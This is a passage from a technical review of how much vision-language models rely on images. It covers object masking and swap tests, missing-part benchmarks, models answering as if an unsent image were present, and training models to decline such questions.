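This is some evidence against a simple bag of patches. A model that merely pooled local evidence might be expected to favour the ink colour, which is available in any patch that contains ink and survives any shuffle, while a word depends on strokes and letters in a particular order. When the study replaced the colour words with nonsense words, CLIP chose the ink colour 78% of the time. This shows that the word's meaning matters, but it does not isolate the effect of letter order, because the examples, such as "GREL" for "green", change some of the letters as well as their order.

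Reading may also be a special case, because captions on the web often repeat the text in a picture. Training on these captions therefore rewards an encoder much more for learning to read than for learning the layout of a face or a kitchen.

Unlike the Stroop task, David Navon's 1977 "forest before trees" experiments compared a whole with its parts, using large letters made up of small ones. People named the small letters more slowly when the large letter conflicted with them, but conflicting small letters did not slow them down when they named the large one. Among the tests of complete models, those using repainted faces and words are the most similar to Navon's letters, and the models often missed the large shape that people could see.

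## Masking or replacing the object a question asks about

Shuffling and repainting alter the whole picture. Testing whether a model answers from scene context requires a narrower change that removes one object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues used such changes, along with some cruder ones, to test seven open models: LLaVA-1.5, three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Molmo. They concluded that the models' reliance on images is "shallow" and that benchmark accuracy hides this. Scene context seems to influence the answers, but several of the results also have other explanations.

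### Three explanations of stable accuracy

The study started from a puzzling result on POPE, a yes/no test of object presence. When the researchers randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens just before they reached the language model, LLaVA-1.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost only about three points. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

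Lan and colleagues give three possible explanations. The image tokens may be redundant, so the remaining ones repeat what the deleted ones contained. The questions may need only coarse cues, such as the general look of a kitchen. Or the model may rely on regularities in language, answering based on which things usually appear together.

Random deletion can't distinguish between these explanations, because it rarely removes an object completely. The small objects in Neo and colleagues' photographs covered about 13 of LLaVA-1.5's tokens. If each token has a 75% chance of being deleted, the chance of losing all 13 is 0.75¹³, or about 2%, and about three survive on average.

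Removing selected tokens is more informative than removing random ones. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cut the smaller LLaVA-1.5's naming score from 58% to 19% by overwriting the object's tokens, which were only 8% of the total. Overwriting 48% of the tokens at random cut the score only to 55%, and random overwriting on this scale lowered InternVL-3.5's score from 83% to 82%. The evidence was therefore concentrated in the object's tokens but redundant across them, which is enough to explain why random deletion does so little harm.

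However, that result applies only to some photographs, because the researchers' filter had excluded the cases where coarse cues or language were enough. Their experiment shows that redundancy can produce stable accuracy, but it doesn't show how often the other two explanations apply.

### Blacking out most of the picture

Lan and colleagues next altered the images themselves. In one test they blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter, leaving a quarter of the picture visible. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with intact images, 81% with three quarters black and 50% without an image. The relative corruption error, the share of visual gain lost, is

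(96 − 81) / (96 − 50) = 15 / 46 ≈ 33%.

Masking three quarters of the image removed a third of what the image contributed to the model's accuracy. Lan and colleagues take a mismatch of this sort as a sign that accuracy is insensitive to visual evidence, since they expect accuracy to fall in proportion to the evidence removed. But if every object were a dot placed at random, a model that answered "yes" only when the object was visible would find a quarter of the objects and score 62.5%. Larger objects, such as a sofa or a person, often extend into the visible quarter, so even a model that never guesses should score higher.

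In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", with three quarters of the picture black, Qwen3-VL-32B confirmed 67% of the objects that were present and wrongly reported only 1% of those that were absent. This suggests that it wasn't guessing freely, because a model that answered mainly from the kind of scene should also have reported absent objects that would fit there. Gemma 3 seems to have guessed more, confirming 82% of present objects and reporting 19% of absent ones. The researchers could have settled the question by separately counting the objects that lay entirely in the black area.

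The no-image score also isn't a good measure of what the models would guess from the wording alone. Some of the models require a picture, so Lan and colleagues gave them a plain black one. Five of the seven then never said "yes", and Molmo almost never did. Always answering "no" scores 50% on POPE, but "no" is also the correct answer for a black picture, which contains no objects.

Language has a clearer influence on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that often need general knowledge. With a black picture, the models scored between 38% and 51%, above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Lan and colleagues describe all the no-image scores as near chance. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 90% with intact images, 72% with three quarters of the image black and 51% with no image, so blacking out three quarters removed 46% of its visual gain. In raw points,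 this loss is only slightly larger than the one on POPE.

### Masking only the object

For the object tests, Lan and colleagues used the alterations described in the opening section: an exact mask over the object, a black box around it, or a swap for an unrelated object. These are the percentages of "yes" answers to POPE questions whose original answer was "yes":

| Model | Intact | Exact mask | Box | Swap |
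|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | – |

On MME, the models scored between 74% and 85% before masking. The exact mask lowered their scores to between 48% and 65%, and the box lowered them to between 20% and 45%. The larger drops are probably due to the many MME questions about details, such as a colour or a number, that can't be inferred from the surroundings.

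The paper also lists "yes" rates for A-OKVQA of 66% to 80% with the mask and 60% to 74% with the box. These must be accuracies, because the questions are multiple-choice and the figures for intact images are identical to the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. Models scored up to 51% with the black picture, so a large part of these scores may not come from the image.

Lan and colleagues say that the exact mask completely removes the object, and they infer from the high "yes" rates on POPE that the surrounding scene may be enough to support the answer. But the mask leaves the object's outline, which is also evidence. Eppel and colleagues found that vision-language models are good at matching outlines, especially those of familiar objects.

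Researchers who study image classifiers have known about this problem for some time. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the shape of a mask can reveal an object's category, which distorts estimates of how much a classifier relies on the hidden pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, expressed the leak as an equation. Let C be the object's category, M the mask and x′ the picture after masking. Writing I for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another,

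I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the total information the masked picture gives about the category. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask's shape gives alone. The last term corrects for any of the mask's information that the picture doesn't show. If the mask is plainly visible, as a flat black patch in a photograph usually is, the last term is zero and the shape's information counts in full. A high "yes" rate under an exact mask can therefore come from the scene, the outline or both.

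The box lowered the "yes" rate further for every model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate could have dropped from 90% to 74% because the box hides the object's outline or because it also covers some of the surroundings. Testing a mask with the same area as the exact one but the outline of another object would distinguish these two explanations.

It is also unclear what the right answer is. If a baseball player's arm ends in a black rectangle, a person might well say that the picture contains a glove with something covering it. The models had no instruction to treat black areas as empty, so "yes" can be a reasonable inference. It can even draw on configuration, since the patch is where a glove would be. Covering the object's own pixels lowered the "yes" rate in every case, which shows that those pixels matter, but the mask results are weak evidence that the models answered without using the image.

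### Replacing the object

Replacing the object largely avoids these problems. Gemini 3 edited each picture to swap the object for something unrelated, so there was no black shape and the right answer was "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. With only 117 pictures, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The differences between InternVL3 and the two larger Qwen3-VL models are therefore not meaningful, but LLaVA-1.5 clearly did worse than Qwen3-VL-4B.

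Some "yes" answers would occur even without a swap, because models sometimes report absent objects. On the unedited POPE pictures, the paper gives false-positive rates between 1% and 12% for the seven models, again with "unknown" as a possible answer. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 4%, far below its 63% after the swap. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a baseball glove suits a baseball field better than many of the absent objects in POPE suit their scenes. A matched baseline would ask about objects that fit the scene equally well but were never in it. A high false-positive rate on those questions would also point to scene context, but it would show that the models respond to the scene in general and not to something left over from the edit.

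*BEAF* (2024), a benchmark that compares answers before and after an object is removed, warns that even a leftover tail can reveal a missing cat. Lan and colleagues checked the edited pictures by hand and discarded those without a clear replacement, but they don't report how often people answered "no" to the same questions about the final pictures. If one edit in ten left something recognisable, up to ten percentage points of the "yes" rate could be correct answers.

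Other studies have used controls that would help here. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) replaced objects with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. It also regenerated the original object in its own place, which shows whether the editing alone changes a model's answers. To check automatically that the new object was present, the study asked a LLaVA model, which is a weakness because LLaVA models tend to say "yes". An editor may also change more than its target. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) addressed this risk by also removing the objects with a second, very different editing program, and its main findings held.

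The form of the question also affects the error rate. When asked directly about the objects that Schaumlöffel and colleagues had erased, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 wrongly answered "yes" in 56% to 70% of cases, while they listed the objects unprompted in 27% to 45%. Mentioning an object evidently encourages a "yes", but many errors remained without a mention, and scene context is a natural explanation for those. *HII-DPO* (2026) likewise attributes LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of objects removed from the picture to associations between scenes and the objects that usually occur in them.

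### Missing parts and current models

The models in these swap and removal tests are small or old. In October 2026, Luo, Guo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on nine current models (*MissingBench-Verified*). They edited photographs of ordinary objects, removing from each one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. Each of the 452 edited pictures has its original as a control. The models had to say whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

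The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original pictures, but they correctly answered "not visible" in 40% to 70% of cases on the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 70%, followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash at 60% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%. Every model was more likely to call a missing part clearly visible than hard to see.

Three people answered the same questions without knowing which pictures had been edited, and they were right about 98% of the missing parts. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers redid an edit when at least two of the three still saw the part or found the editing too obvious. It does mean that the edits worked, which is uncertain for the Gemini 3 swap. The answer "visible" also can't be a fair guess about a hidden part, because background now fills the space where the part was.

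A model that always said "visible" would get every original right, so the originals don't control for a tendency to give that answer whatever the picture shows. To address this, a second version of the test had five of the models list all the parts they could see, without any hint about which one mattered. They included the removed part in 20% to 49% of their lists for the edited pictures, compared with 86% to 90% for the originals. So the models responded to the removal, but they often described the object as it normally is.

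The expectation here comes more from the object than from the scene. A bicycle suggests a handlebar whether it is in a street or a studio. Much as with scene context, the model fills in an absent detail from the whole it recognises, but a test of scenes alone would not detect this effect.

Telling the models that the part was missing corrected only some of their errors. Luo and colleagues gave them a simulated object-detector report that the part had not been found. The average score rose from 51% to 58% when the report came before the question, and to 66% when it came after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider. Even then, between 44% and 85% of each model's original errors remained.

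### "Unknown" as an answer, and open-ended lists

A yes/no question forces a model to pick an answer even when it has no basis for either one. Lan and colleagues therefore repeated their whole-image tests with "unknown" as a third option. With three quarters of the picture black, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. With a completely black picture, only InternVL3 ever chose it, in 11% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have little ability to express uncertainty.

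That judgement is too harsh for the black picture, since "no" is a sensible answer. Heavy random noise is a better test, because the picture may still contain the object. When noise made up 75% of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 78%. Molmo chose it 16% of the time, and the other four models almost never did. Without the "unknown" option, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 had scored only 60% and 54% on these pictures, so choosing it was reasonable. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose "unknown" but still got 70% right, so a definite answer was often justified for that model.

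Accuracy punishes this caution. With "unknown" available, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the noisy pictures fell to 15%, because every "unknown" counted as an error. Lan and colleagues did not offer the option for masked objects, where it would have been most useful: a model that thinks a black rectangle might hide a glove could have said so. (The next section covers training models to decline.)

For an open-ended test, they asked a model to list the most likely objects in the picture and ranked every possible first word piece of its answer by probability. Across the 117 pictures, the target object's median rank was 85 with the originals and 458 after the swap. Its average probability fell from 0.00069 to 0.00014.

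Lan and colleagues read the low ranks as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly, even when it is visible. The ranks can't show this, because a list may begin with "The", a number or the most prominent object, and an object that the model would name third can then have a very low probability at the start. The change after the swap is more informative. The object lost 79% of its probability, so the model did detect that the object was gone. Complete lists, like those that Luo and colleagues collected, are a more direct measure.

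### Weakened support behind an unchanged answer

A model may keep its answer while becoming less sure of it. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p is the probability that the model gives each word as its answer. A margin of zero means that the two are equally likely. The average margins, again for questions whose original answer was "yes", were:

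| Picture | Average margin | Equivalent odds of "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Exact mask | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Box | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| Swap | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
| Black picture | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 |

Every alteration weakened the support for "yes", and each of the mask, the box and the swap did so in at least 86% of cases. Counting answers misses most of this, because an answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the exact mask cost only six points of the "yes" rate, yet it may have made the model much less certain. (The paper gives one set of margins, not one for each model, so this can't be checked.)

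The average margin was almost the same whether the glove was covered with a black box or swapped for another object. The swap should have pushed the margin well below zero, because it shows that something else is there, while a box leaves open whether there is a glove. Unless many of the edits were faulty, the scene favoured "yes" and the replacement did little to offset it.

### Does the encoder blur the picture?

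Lan and colleagues suggest the cause may be in the vision encoder. They divided the grid of patches into 16 blocks and compared the vectors within and between blocks, layer by layer. In the deeper layers, vectors from different blocks became more alike, and by layer 23 they were nearly uniform. They also sorted the vectors into 16 clusters, which matched regions of the picture best around layer 7 and less well after that. The effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the vectors use, dropped sharply after the first 12 layers.

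The rise in similarity between blocks is partly a product of the method. The researchers compared individual vectors within a block, but compared averages between blocks. Averaging shrinks the parts that differ from vector to vector and keeps the part they share. Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part and an unrelated individual part of the same length. Two single vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Averages of 36 vectors, the number in each block of a 24-by-24 grid, have a similarity of 36/37, or about 0.97, even though no vector contains information about its neighbours.

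The other two measures don't have this flaw, and the loss of spatial detail in the deeper layers agrees with the position tests in the opening section. But an encoder can lose a patch's exact location and still keep its content. If the encoder had spread each object over the whole grid, overwriting 8% of the tokens on the object could not have done far more damage than overwriting 48% at random. Lan and colleagues also didn't test whether models with more uniform vectors were worse at noticing a swap. They offer the encoder analysis only as a possible explanation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

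Luo and colleagues looked for the problem later in the process, in the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B. The model correctly reported only 29% of the missing parts. But when a simple classifier read the model's internal state for an edited picture and an original, it identified the edited one about 90% of the time at almost every layer. The model's own immediate answers did so 82% of the time. The model may therefore detect the missing part but fail to use the information.

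However, the classifier may have detected the editing itself. When Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on the image tokens, one using tokens from a region far from the missing part did as well as one using tokens from the part's own location. Changing the prompt gives firmer evidence that the model has unused information. Prompting it to be a careful visual inspector and work step by step raised its score on missing parts from 29% to 46%, while the rate at which it wrongly reported parts as missing rose only from about 3% to 7.5%.

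### Restoring the model's internal state

Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, tried to repair the damage that masking does inside a model. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to draw a box around a named object in a photograph. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5. The model found 59% of the objects in intact photographs and 7% when the object's region was filled with the picture's average colour.

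Just before the model chooses each word piece, its internal state consists of 2,560 numbers. Juanico ran the model on the masked picture and replaced some of these numbers with those from the intact picture, to test whether a small, well-chosen set was enough to restore the original performance. Replacing all of them restores it almost by construction, since the model computes its output from this state.

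Juanico restored the 500 numbers in the model's final state that most influence the coordinates it writes, and this recovered 10.6% of the performance lost to masking. Restoring a random 500 recovered 8.8%, and restoring the 500 that masking usually disturbed most recovered 11.0%. When half of the numbers were restored, the most influential half recovered 77% and a random half about 74%. The information the model needs to place the box is spread across most of its final state, so the numbers that most influence the coordinates are not especially useful for repairing them.

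In a milder version, a patch covered 40% of the object's box. The model still found 50% to 53% of the objects, whichever numbers Juanico restored. Restoring the 1,000 most influential numbers gave 50.3%, slightly worse than the 52.1% from restoring a random 1,000. The most influential numbers did better than random ones only when Juanico restored half of the state. The part of an object left visible is evidently enough for this model to locate most of the objects it could locate without the patch.

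The restored numbers come from a run in which the model saw the object, so they don't measure what it can infer from the surroundings. The drop to 7% without restoration is more relevant to Lan and colleagues' results. The blank patch marked exactly where the object had been, so the model could have been right by mistaking the patch for the object and drawing a box around it. It rarely did, and in 38% of cases it produced no usable box, which would include any reply saying that the object wasn't there.

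On POPE, the same model still answered "yes" for 75% of objects covered by a black mask of their exact shape and 44% of objects covered by a black box. It seems able to report an object as present without treating the blank area as that object, so those answers more likely came from the surrounding scene than from the silhouette. However, a patch of average colour is less conspicuous than a black one, and the two studies used different photographs.

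## Answers given when there is no image

A picture that is completely covered is still an input to the model. Most of the models that Lan and colleagues tested on POPE answered "no" to every question about a plain black picture. If the image is left out instead, the language model receives no image tokens, only a question that refers to an image. The sensible reply is that the image is missing, but several studies in 2026 found that models often answer as if they had seen one.

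### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds, number plates and floor plans, and sent only the text to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

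In more than 60% of cases, averaged over the categories, the models answered as if there were an image. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% with an added instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence". Many replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

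The judge checks only whether a reply admits that there is no image or shows doubt, not whether it describes an image. This matters little for long replies like these, but a lot for short ones. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses nearly the same judge on models instructed to give no explanation and to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter. A reply of "B" contains no admission or sign of doubt, so the judge counts it as a mirage, although it may be an ordinary guess.

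The required output format can considerably change how often a model answers without an image. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the company removed the images from questions about scientific charts and counted how often a model still attempted an answer. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time under strict rules such as "Only output an integer", compared with 54% under more lenient rules. For GPT-5.1 the rules made almost no difference (34.3% and 34.1%). A high mirage rate can therefore be partly due to a model following instructions that leave no room to decline.

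### Imagined scans

Asadi and colleagues looked more closely at medicine, where a failed upload could lead a model to diagnose a scan it never received. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe "this imaging of my" chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart trace, skin mole or pathology slide and give a final diagnosis, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diagnoses of disease were much more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

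The researchers call this a bias towards pathology. The bias may partly be a reasonable inference from the request, because people who ask for a diagnosis of their own scan are more likely than average to be ill. A neutral request to describe a scan would better test what the model reports by default. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 reported a normal chest when asked whether a missing chest X-ray showed anything abnormal. Whatever its cause, the bias is dangerous because someone who reads only the report can't tell that there was no scan.

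### Benchmark scores without images

The same study also ran standard benchmarks with the images removed. The paper gives the number of questions that three models answered correctly in this condition, from which we can work out their no-image baselines. The table shows accuracy without and then with images:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
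| MMMU-Pro (university subjects, four options) | 25% | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 20% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | about 20% | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |

All nine no-image scores are well above guessing. But Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest with images, scored lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Its lead comes from gaining more from the images, not from a stronger language prior.

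Asadi and colleagues summarise such results with a "mirage score", the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the models' mirage scores were 70% to 80%. The score doesn't correct for chance, so on a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them gets a mirage score of 62.5% even with no language prior. Asadi and colleagues also say that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding images. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, more than it scored without images on either benchmark.

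### What the language prior consists of

A model can score above chance without the image for several reasons. The simplest is general knowledge. Most kitchens contain a kettle, and a patient's age and symptoms narrow down the diagnosis even without a scan. The wrong answer options may be implausible, which makes the right one easier to guess. A benchmark's questions may also follow patterns that come from how they were written and have nothing to do with the subject. LLaVA-1.5 benefits from a crude pattern of this kind when it habitually answers "1" on MathVista. Finally, the model may have seen the test questions in training.

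Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer using only regularities in the text. They trained a small language model with no vision encoder on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. It is not a fair comparison of skill, because the small model was trained on questions from the same source.

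Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's no-image accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name gives no information about the patient or cell in question, so the model probably learned the benchmark's typical patterns or some of its questions during training.

### Guessing on request

Asadi and colleagues compared two no-image baselines for GPT-5.1. In one, they left out the image without comment, and the model answered as if an image were there. In the other, they added a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy on all three benchmarks in the table was lower when the model was asked to guess. Within MMMU-Pro, asking for a guess lowered accuracy in 23 subjects, raised it in five, and made no difference in two.

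They infer that the model works in two modes. When asked to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text, while in the "mirage mode" it also draws on hidden patterns that it associates with questions about images. That is possible, but the experiment changed more than whether the model was told the image was missing. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and it kept the earlier instruction to answer "based on the provided image", which contradicts the added sentence. The comparison also covers only one model.

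Asking a model to guess without the image may give a baseline that underestimates the language prior, which makes the visual gain look too large and the model too robust. Suppose a model scores 80% with intact images and 60% with half of each image covered. With a no-image baseline of 50%, the relative corruption error is 20/30, or 67%. If a guessing prompt had instead given a baseline of 40%, the error would be 20/40, or 50%.

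### Why training may allow it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way models learn. Training minimises the average of −log p(a | q, v), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a after receiving question q and image v. Let A, Q and V stand for the answers, questions and images in the training data, and let H be entropy, the average uncertainty. The lowest possible losses are

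with the image: H(A | Q, V); without it: H(A | Q).

The difference between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds once the question is known. If "Is there a kettle in this kitchen?" has the answer "yes" in 95% of the training examples, a model that ignores the pictures can get within 0.29 bits of a perfect one. If the answers were evenly split, it would fall short by a full bit.

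This shows that ignoring the image can be nearly optimal, but not that training produces models that ignore it, because a model can still lower its loss slightly by using the image. The gap is also an average, so it can be small even if the image is essential for some of the questions.

The second part of the argument is that ordinary training examples always include a suitable image, so nothing in training determines what a model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images it would expect:

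p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) p(v | q).

They then approximate this sum by the answer for the most likely image. People tend to photograph, publish and ask about things that are worth noticing, so the most likely image for a medical question may well show a disease. That would explain the invented melanomas, but the paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

If the model's expectations about images match its training data, the sum in the formula equals p(a | q), which is the language prior. A model that imagines images and a model that answers straight from the text would then give each answer equally often, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether a model is imagining images.

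### How many questions need the image

To test how predictable answers are in practice, Ahmed and colleagues asked five models 4,751 questions from ten domains without showing them the images. At least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions, but with five attempts at each question, some answers could be right by chance. On the multiple-choice questions the figure was 61.0%, while five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. Unlike random guessers, the models sometimes declined to answer, and GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions. The open-ended questions are more informative because a random guess is almost never right, and at least one model answered 17.5% of them correctly.

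The accuracy gained from the image varied enormously between domains. These are averages over the five models:

| Domain | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 1 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
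| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 77 |

The gain from adding images ranges from 1.2 to 77.3 points. A model can't guess the total on an invoice, but the description that comes with a medical case may be enough for a diagnosis. The gain also depends on the models and the set-up. On MedXpertQA-MM, images added 1.2 points in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, who cut most models off after 128 tokens, but 39.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier study, which let the models reason at length. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a question can be answered without the image, since the models may have failed to use it.

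### Training models to decline

The proposed remedy has two stages. The first adjusts the projector so that a question's vector matches the right image better than four wrong ones. The second trains the language model on each question four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. In the last three cases, the correct response is to decline to answer.

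Ahmed and colleagues applied this recipe to ten models in 15 training runs. A judge that had captions of the images scored the replies. It didn't count a reply as a mirage if the reply pointed out the problem or described what a wrong image really showed. Mirage rates on the black and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because the judge counted many replies as mirages that human annotators did not.

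The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs show where the remedy works and what it costs:

| Input | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Questions wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest case is a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The share of valid questions that models declined varied widely between runs of the same recipe, from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. On MMStar, which was not part of the training, the recipe cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy stayed at about 56%.

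The control experiments support the theory's claim about a gap in the training examples much better than its claim about the training loss. Extra training with only the right images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, and teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%. The improvement came from training with black and wrong images, as one would expect if the problem is a gap in the examples. The first stage, which was meant to correct the training loss, raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone, and a version of that stage closer to the theory left the rate almost unchanged.

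None of this training used partly covered pictures. When the researchers blurred valid images, however, one of the trained versions declined 63% of the questions, up from 29%. A model like this would probably decline more often on heavily masked pictures too. In an occlusion test that counts only correct answers, that would look like fragility, even when declining was right.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

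A model might also ignore an image it is given, and its reply would look the same as one based on the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect this from the internal states of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out other cases.

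To keep the classifiers from just learning topics, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but opposite labels. A linear classifier trained on the internal states identified the label 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies got 64.9% for Ovis and 52.2% for Qwen. So the internal states contain some information about the label beyond the wording, but not much.

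A second classifier used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, and reached 91.8% and 77.4%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the classifier may do little more than detect that one reply was a refusal. The label it predicts depends on whether the two replies are alike or the second is a refusal, and the researchers recorded the internal states while the model processed those replies.

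The label's main weakness is that it records only whether the image changed the answer, so it can miss cases where the model used the image. Asked whether there is a kettle in a kitchen, a model may answer "yes" without the image because kitchens usually have one, and "yes" with the image because it detects one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a heuristic and that their evidence is correlational.

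They also propose that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, while in others it builds a false image internally. Their main evidence is that the labels were easier to predict on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain little information, than on the two benchmarks with richer text. This difference could have many causes, and they present the idea as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the supposed false image inside the model and checking whether the answer also changes.

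### What this means for occlusion tests

GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them, a gain of about 28 points. Suppose it scored 62% with half of every image covered. It would have kept 82% of its accuracy but only half of the gain from images. The 82% figure makes the model look more robust because it includes the roughly 48 points available without any image, which covering the images would hardly affect.

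To find out which questions make up those 48 points, an experimenter has to compare the conditions question by question, not just by overall score, and repeat the no-image run so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. If a model consistently gets a question wrong without an image and right with a half-covered one, that is evidence that it used the visible half.

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, and the no-image test cannot detect whether it does. Asadi and colleagues say that they "do not claim that models never use images", and one of their results shows that models do use them. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining 428 questions, the three models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% with the images.

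On the questions left in MicroVQA, the same models scored 15.4% to 23.2%, about what guessing would give. This doesn't show that their original scores came entirely from language priors, because the filter also removes easy questions and keeps those with misleading wording. Even if three models guessed at random, the filter would remove about half of a set of five-option questions.

The wrong-image tests give more direct evidence. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate was 73.9% for black images, 37.5% for wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% for wrong images from another domain. If the model had ignored its input, the three rates would have been equal. They were lower for wrong images because its answers often identified the mismatch or described what was really there. In the remaining cases it answered as if the wrong picture were the right one, because the language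 prior or a superficial resemblance between the pictures outweighed the image's content.

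## Questions about the hidden parts of a scene

When a parked van hides half of a bicycle, a model may fail to recognise the bicycle, or it may recognise it but be unable to work out what the van is hiding. Blanking out patches of an image mostly tests whether a model can recognise partly hidden objects. To test whether it can work out what is hidden, researchers have to ask about the hidden part, for instance how many wheels the whole bicycle has. Models can match people at recognising partly hidden objects, but they do much worse at questions about what is hidden.

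### Naming objects seen through small openings

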